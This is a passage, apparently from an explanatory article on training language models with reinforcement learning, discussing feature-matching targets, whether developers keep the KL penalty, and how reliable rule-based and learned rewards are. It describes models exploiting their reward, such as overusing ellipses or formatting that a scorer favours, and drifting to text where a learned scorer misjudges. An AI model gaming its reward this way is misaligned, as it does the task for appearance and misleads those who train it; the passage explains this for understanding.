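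*Matching Features, Not Tokens* takes another approach, giving the model the average features of real text as a target instead of a score to maximise. If ellipses were one of those features and 5% of human texts contained one, the model would do best by using them in 5% of its outputs, whereas a score that rewards ellipses would lead it to use them in every output. This protection covers only the features in the loss, and the target includes any faults in the reference texts.

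### Current practice

Developers differ on whether to use the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues write that developers training with rule-based rewards have generally dropped it in recent work, so that models can move further from where they started. They cite the 2025 reports on two open models, GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3. The developers of Kimi K2, another open model from 2025, kept the penalty to make training more stable.

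Dropping the penalty makes more sense when a rule checks the answer. A program that compares a number with the correct one is as accurate on strange text as on ordinary text, so moving away from the reference model doesn't make the reward less reliable. The penalty then mainly slows learning, as it did for the smaller model on GSM8K. But rules can still reward the wrong thing, such as formatting, and after a long run the model may no longer find solutions that the original model would have found.

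A learned scorer is most reliable on text like its training data, which often comes largely from the starting model. When a developer removes the KL penalty, the outputs can move away from that text while the scorer stays the same.
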